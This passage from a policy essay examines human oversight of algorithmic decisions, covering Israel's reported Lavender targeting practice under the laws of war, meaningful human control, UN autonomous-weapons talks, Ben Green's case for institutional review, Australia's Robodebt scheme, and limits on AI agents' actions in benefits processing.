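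Some of the story is therefore well established. The military confirms that Lavender exists and that analysts use it, and one of its officers described software that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. The 37,000 names, the 90 percent, the 20 seconds and the limits on civilian deaths rest on anonymous testimony, which Fortune (2024) said it could not verify. The anonymous officers had first-hand knowledge, and some of what they admitted reflects badly on them, which makes their testimony more credible. But six sources interviewed by one journalist can't establish how the whole army worked.

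*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot settle the matter without full access to the systems. But Sylvia thinks the large number of strikes makes it less likely that people thoroughly analysed every target. This supports the claim that reviews were hurried, but not any specific figure for how many seconds they took.

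### What the law requires of the person approving an attack

Three relevant rules of the law of armed conflict bind Israel as customary law, although it has not joined the 1977 treaty that sets them out in detail.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects, and requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A member of an armed group's fighting force is a lawful target even when asleep at home, but an ordinary police officer or rescue worker is generally a civilian, even if the armed group pays their salary. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected from it. Lawyers judge compliance with these rules by what a reasonable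 commander would have concluded from the information available before the attack, so a strike that kills the wrong person is not automatically unlawful.

None of these rules sets a minimum time for approval. A commander could lawfully approve a strike in 20 seconds if analysts she had reason to trust had spent two days on the file. The legal question is whether somebody verified the target. The military says an analyst always did, but the officers say nobody asked whether the particular man targeted was a militant. If the officers are right, the approval could not have met the duty of precaution, however long it took.

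The duty to verify targets requires doing what is feasible for each attack. The best defence of the reported practice is that checking a sample of several hundred targets served as the verification. Tired analysts working by hand might have been wrong more than 10 percent of the time, and the law doesn't name a required level of certainty. One of Abraham's sources also argued that in war there is no time to investigate every target. But the officers knew where most of the mistakes came from, and someone already listening to a voice on the phone to check that the speaker was male might also have tried to confirm his identity.

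One hundred analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days to spend an hour on each of 37,000 names. That is a serious delay in wartime, and too long to wait if a man is about to fire a rocket. Waiting is much easier to justify if he is a junior militant asleep at home. Human Rights Watch concludes that if the military acted on the system's output without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result, it violated the laws of war and may have committed war crimes.

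A fixed limit on civilian deaths is also hard to reconcile with proportionality. Suppose a junior militant is at home with 14 civilians. A limit of 15 would allow the strike whether he builds rockets or guards a storeroom, though the military advantage of killing him is very different in each case. As Sylvia points out, the US military also used a numerical limit in Iraq and Afghanistan, though Western militaries have tolerated far fewer civilian deaths than Israel's reportedly did. A limit can be a sensible safeguard if strikes above it require a senior officer's approval and somebody still judges each strike below it. The IDF says it assesses every strike individually.

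The commander also has to allow for doubt about the target. If there is a 90 percent chance that the man is a militant and, independently, an 80 percent chance that he is at home, the strike has a 72 percent chance of killing a militant (0.9 × 0.8). The strike endangers his family even if he is not a militant or is not at home. A commander who treats both facts as certain overstates the expected advantage by nearly 40 percent.

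### Tracking and tracing

The law of armed conflict governs attacks, whatever technology the attackers use. Meaningful human control, a standard that campaigners and diplomats developed for autonomous weapons, concerns the relationship between people and the technology. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

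The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the software. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to appreciate that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects.

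On this account, a person's approval of each output is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. An automatic brake that reliably stops for pedestrians can be under meaningful human control without anyone operating it. An officer who presses "approve" all day may add no control.

If the officers' account is accurate, the practice failed the tracking condition. It matters morally whether the man carrying a phone is a militant or the militant's brother, but neither the software nor the 20-second check would have responded to the difference. Lowering the threshold on days with few targets was worse, because people became targets when the army wanted more targets, though nothing about them had changed.

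One could object that this tracked the commanders' reasons if they wanted many strikes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that only relevant moral reasons count, but then someone has to say which those are. In war, the rules on distinction and proportionality are a reasonable place to start.

Tracing is harder to judge, but it probably succeeds at the level of those who authorised the practice. Whoever authorised general use of the list after seeing the sample knew roughly how often it would be wrong, and so did B. It is less clear that they saw the consequences as their own. "The machine did it coldly," B. told Abraham. "And that made it easier." Another officer added about 1,200 people to a home-tracking system on his own initiative and recognised only later how serious that decision was. Sir David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, similarly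 told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, people had set the wrong rules, though he also warned against jumping to conclusions about a system that no outsider had examined.

So the reported practice could lack meaningful human control without leaving a responsibility gap. Blaming only the officer who had 20 seconds would make him a moral crumple zone for the people who set the threshold and the pace. The procedure the IDF describes would satisfy both conditions if analysts follow it.

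### Sparrow's argument and the case for better targeting

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it would be wrong to use weapons that choose their own targets, because a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He held that nobody can justly be held responsible for deaths caused by a truly autonomous weapon. Its programmers are not responsible for its choices if they warned buyers that it might attack the wrong targets. Blaming the commander would be unfair because her orders don't determine whom it kills. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

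The argument is weakest on the commander, whom Himmelreich would hold responsible because the deaths depended on her order. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons but does not consider Lavender one, because people decide separately whether to attack. If the officers' account is true, the problem with Lavender is that identifiable people accepted a known rate of error, rather than that nobody could be responsible.

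Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has argued that armed robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers, because robots don't need to fire in self-defence and don't feel fear or anger. B. defended Lavender on similar grounds, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. According to the NZ Herald, the military told the Washington Post that its tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made targeting more accurate.

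Greater accuracy can save lives, and a civilian under bombardment would presumably prefer the method that kills fewer civilians, whatever philosophers conclude about responsibility. But the death toll also depends on how many strikes the method allows. Suppose analysts working by hand identify 100 targets a month and get ten wrong, while a system identifies 5,000 and gets 5 percent wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of people wrongly targeted rises from 10 to 250. Sylvia thinks that AI could reduce civilian deaths, for example by quickly showing a planner what each choice of bomb would do to people nearby, but that Israel seems to have used it to produce targets faster. If so, Arkin's argument supports a different use of AI from the one the officers described.

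### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because the United States, Russia and others opposed it. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law covers the technology. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them.

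Instead, a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it will be legally binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and still wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

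Even a binding treaty might not cover systems like Lavender. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, and both the military and its critics say that a person approved each of Lavender's targets. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, a token reviewer could be enough to get around the rule. The drafters could prevent this by specifying what a person must verify before an attack. In *ICRC president*, a speech to the UN Security Council three days after the conference, Spoljaric (2026) took a broader view that would include target lists, insisting that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put hostilities beyond human control.

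### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also try to limit the military's use of it by contract. Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

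The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

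The government reasonably argues that a commander needs to know a supplier will not change or withdraw a system during an operation. A supplier can promise this and still refuse in advance to sell its model for certain uses. The refusal would need careful wording, because a contract that excluded only "autonomous weapons" would let the buyer use the model to write target lists, as long as a person spent 20 seconds reviewing each name.

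## The proposal to oversee institutions instead of single decisions

According to the Israeli officers, the most important decisions about Lavender concerned the threshold and the pace, which nobody could have corrected by examining one name more closely. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that governments make the same mistake in welfare, policing and bail when they rely on a person to check each result. They should first require the agency to show that it ought to use the system at all.

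### Forty-one policies

Green collected laws, bills, official guidance, and documents about two disputed kinds of American risk score. One kind is used in criminal courts, and the other helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. He searched for recent legislation on AI and privacy, read academic and news articles, and reviewed documents from the companies and agencies behind the scores. He found 41 documents with official rules or guidance on how people should oversee government algorithms. He then grouped them by the principle each one emphasized most, without setting the categories in advance.

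Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that a person keeps the discretion to depart from the system's output. Seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but between them they suggest that an overseer should be able to disagree with the system, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information.

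The numbers are weak evidence of how common each approach is. Eleven of the first twenty are EU data protection laws or national versions of them, and ten of the next fourteen concern the risk scores that Green picked because they were controversial. But his two criticisms don't depend on the numbers.

### Two charges against oversight

Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies ask, testing the strictest policies, which require meaningful input, against the research. Judges can already disagree with a risk score, and often do so to detain people whose scores favor release. Explanations can backfire, as they did for the clinicians choosing antidepressants. An algorithm may also change how overseers think, even when they don't simply defer to it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations,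 apparently without noticing.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Wilson and colleagues, the critics of "humanwashing", cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Together they did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is awkward for agencies, which usually buy a system because it predicts better than their staff.

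Still, some overseers do well, such as the clinicians who read knee scans with an AI's help. Green himself cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The evidence supports the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works until someone has tested it, and his proposal requires no more than that.

The second charge is that requiring oversight lends legitimacy to faulty systems. Lawmakers worry less about a bad algorithm if a person must approve its results, and the people who chose the algorithm can blame that person when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

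Green adds that some objections would remain even if overseers made no mistakes. If a city uses facial recognition to track people at protests, an officer who removes every false match makes the tracking more effective and makes it harder for critics to argue that the city should stop.

It is harder to prove that human oversight legitimizes AI systems than that it performs poorly. Green shows that officials and courts point to oversight when they defend a system, but not that they would have dropped the system without it. Johann Laux, co-author of the analysis of automation bias in the AI Act, cites research that supports part of the charge. It found that people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop.

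### A fraud detector in two stages

Green's alternative has two stages. The agency first justifies the system in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public, or a body that answers to it, then reviews the report and must approve it before the agency can use the system.

Suppose a state agency pays benefits to 100,000 households, of which 2,000 are cheating, and wants to buy software that flags likely fraud. Under most of the policies Green studied, the agency could buy the software once it promised that a caseworker would confirm each flag.

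Under Green's plan, the agency must first ask whether the proposed use would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was. He mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as uses that many people want banned outright. Fraud detection would probably pass this test. The agency must then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. Software can do most of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. Otherwise people should decide alone, except that when only one of these conditions is met, they can use the algorithm if research shows that it improves their decisions.

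Deciding whether someone meant to deceive the agency takes far more discretion than comparing a household's reported wages with an employer's records. The software should therefore list households for investigation without accusing anyone.

The seller advertises 96 percent accuracy. In the agency's test on 100,000 households, the software flags 5,000, of which 1,500 are cheating and 3,500 are honest, and it misses the other 500 that are cheating. Those 4,000 errors match the advertised accuracy, but software that never flagged anyone would be 98 percent accurate, because only 2,000 of the households are cheating.

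Next the agency has to test the caseworkers. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on ordinary people and then repeating them with real staff. Suppose the caseworkers clear 40 percent of the honest households and 10 percent of the cheats. They would catch 1,350 cheats but wrongly cut off 2,100 honest households. The agency then repeats the test, but requires caseworkers to telephone each household before they decide. They now clear 80 percent of the honest households, and the number wrongly cut off falls to 700.

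The agency should also compare this with what its staff achieve without the software. Suppose they already catch 900 cheats a year and wrongly cut off 200 honest households. The better design then catches 450 more cheats but harms 500 more honest households, and an experiment cannot determine whether that is an improvement.

Someone who answers to voters should therefore make the decision, and the second stage is meant to ensure this. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. The department publishes a report, and the council discusses it at an open meeting and then votes. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how its final rule responds to them.

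These models differ more than Green suggests. The Cambridge council can refuse, whereas under notice-and-comment the agency that wants the software makes the final decision, although a court may review it. The benefits agency would face a more serious test before a state legislative committee. At the hearing, a claimants' group might point out that most of the wrongly flagged households have irregular wages. The committee could reject the software or insist that payments continue until a caseworker reaches the household. If it approves the software, its members will have knowingly accepted the 500 extra mistakes and can't easily blame a caseworker for them.

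### Distrust, recipients and trials

Laux also wants to change the institution around the overseer, but he focuses more on improving the overseer's work. Democracies don't assume that politicians are able and honest, so they hold elections, divide power and let people sue. Laux thinks this "institutionalised distrust" can make a government more trustworthy, and he applies it to people who oversee AI. He wants written justification, rotating auditors, group decisions, limits on each institution's power, ways to complain and sue, and openness about how well oversight works.

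Some of these principles conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years is harder for the seller to win over, but has less time to learn how the system works. Group decisions also need enough people. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match, but Laux points out that two are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgments. If three independent reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority decision is right 78 percent of the time. Two such reviewers disagree in 42 percent of cases, which leaves no majority.

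Laux supports Green's demand for evidence but warns that it can create an illusion of certainty. Researchers can count injuries, but fairness is harder to measure because it depends on values that people dispute. The 500 extra mistakes in the fraud example illustrate this problem.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, focus more on the people who receive public benefits. They want recipients to have formal powers over an agency's use of AI, ideally the power to reject it and at least the power to obtain information. They also want the agency to pay recipients for this work without reducing their benefits. They doubt that thirty days is long enough to comment on a system that took years to build.

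They want agencies to review both single decisions and the whole system. In their example, software regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. A caseworker could correct each file, but it would be better for someone senior to correct the software. They also suggest that if staff fall behind with their reviews, the agency should consider presuming that applicants are eligible. That would give the agency a good financial reason to hire enough reviewers.

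Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite Green for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, but he found nearly the opposite. Elsewhere they accurately report the evidence against that claim.

Walter, whose experiment found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, made a narrower proposal in The Parliament Magazine while the AI Act was still a bill. He wanted the Act to require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. He argued that if overseers could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use it in that form. The trial requirement would cover private companies as well as public agencies, and it is stricter than the tests in the final Act. But a trial run for the seller tests overseers under the seller's caseload and training, which a busy agency may not match. The proposal also gives the public no say in whether an agency should use a system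 that passes.

### What happened when Australia removed the check

The Robodebt scheme shows why agencies should not give up individual review while they improve other safeguards. Before Australia automated its search for welfare overpayments, a compliance officer handled every investigation, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017). An online system took over much of this work in 2016. According to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), a Royal Commission later found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during that phase.

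The calculation assumed that people earned the same amount all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this is unlikely for students and others without standard full-time jobs. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over the whole year, so the student appears to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and to owe money.

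By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that it raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. BTW Media cautions that the scheme used fixed rules and data matching instead of AI, and that it had several phases, some with more staff involvement. These differences between phases help reconcile the Commission's finding with the European Data Protection Supervisor's account of staff who hurried through reviews to meet their targets.

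An officer who asked the student for payslips would have seen the mistake, but one ordered to use averaging would have calculated the same false debt by hand. Tribunal members rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling could help one person while the government sent thousands more notices. This strongly supports Green's view that correcting single decisions is not enough.

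Robodebt also raises a doubt about Green's proposal, because several oversight agencies looked into the scheme without stopping it. The oversight he proposes might have done better because it takes place before launch and includes the power to refuse. The department would have had to explain in public why income averaging was lawful, and welfare lawyers could have replied before anyone received a notice.

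### Experts, majorities and small towns

In Green's plan, the agency that wants a system also writes the justification for it. The agency could run five experiments and report only the one that went best, and few councillors would notice. An independent body should therefore run the tests or at least check them. Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a body to monitor automated decisions (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*), but the government promised only to consider one (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). In April 2026, an opinion piece in The New Daily complained that nothing was yet in place to prevent a repeat of Robodebt's mistakes.

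A good test result can also go out of date. In research that Spatola (2026) describes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, people who got direct answers from AI relied on it more over time and were less able to spot even obvious errors when it later went wrong. A caseworker who does well in a one-day experiment may do much worse after six months of mostly correct flags. Spatola wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after using the AI repeatedly. Green's plan requires monitoring after launch, but an agency that has already spent money and retrained its staff will be reluctant to find a problem.

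Public approval does little to protect people the public dislikes. The Royal Commission called anti-welfare rhetoric "easy populism", according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. A government that promised to recover money from welfare cheats might well have won a vote on Robodebt. In the fraud example, most voters will never be among the 500 households. The order of Green's stages helps a little, because a majority can vote only on systems the agency has already justified. But the agency writes that justification, so claimants also need courts that can overrule the vote. Giving recipients a veto, as *Rethinking the Loop* suggests, would protect them even better, though they might use it to block a system that would mostly help future applicants.

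Cost is a serious objection for small agencies. If a proper evaluation costs $150,000, a state agency with 100,000 cases pays $1.50 per case, while a town with 500 cases pays $300. Towns could share laboratory results and each monitor its own staff, but Green notes that how people respond to an algorithm depends on local details. A town with 500 cases could also easily have people read them instead. For large agencies, the expense looks small compared with the cost of failure. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that Michigan's faulty fraud detection system left the state with $75 million in liability.

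The worst result would be an agency that passed its institutional review and then decided it no longer needed anyone to correct individual cases. Something like this may already be happening in Australian aged care. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily, a person assesses an applicant and enters the details, software calculates the support package, and the assessor cannot override the result. If such software got 97 packages in 100 right, it might deserve approval, but the other three applicants would still need someone who could change the result.

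Green says that simply removing human oversight would be wrong, but his plan would let trustworthy software make most of the decisions that need little discretion. Those decisions should come with a quick appeal to an official with the power to reverse them. The agency should also count the successful appeals, because a cluster of them may be the first sign that the software is wrong about a whole group.

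### When an AI agent takes thousands of steps

Green was writing about algorithms that produce one score or recommendation at a time. The case for institutional oversight is much stronger for AI agents, which carry out whole tasks and choose their own steps as they search records, run other software and send messages.

Suppose the benefits agency uses agents to process 1,000 claims a day, and each claim takes 400 steps. Checking every step for ten seconds would take about 1,100 hours a day, so the agency would need nearly 140 full-time reviewers, who would probably stop paying attention within the first hour. The agency could afford to review only the final recommendations, but this would hide the steps behind them. If each step is right 99.9 percent of the time and errors are independent, about a third of the claims will contain at least one wrong step. Many of these errors will be harmless,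 but a caseworker who sees only the recommendation can't tell which ones matter.

The agency therefore has to decide in advance what the agents may do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which limits the data a system can see, from action control, which limits what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. Action control applies when the agent acts. The benefits agency could let its agents read wage records and draft letters, but block them from stopping a payment until a caseworker agrees. If the agents propose to stop 30 payments a day, four caseworkers can divide the proposals among themselves and spend about an hour on each.

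This arrangement keeps a person at the step that seems most likely to hurt someone, but the agency has to choose the right step. An agent that cannot stop a payment may still be able to mark a claim as "awaiting documents", which could leave a family without money for weeks without a caseworker ever seeing the claim. The agency should look for harmful actions that bypass caseworkers before launch, describe them in its published report, and look again whenever the seller updates the model.
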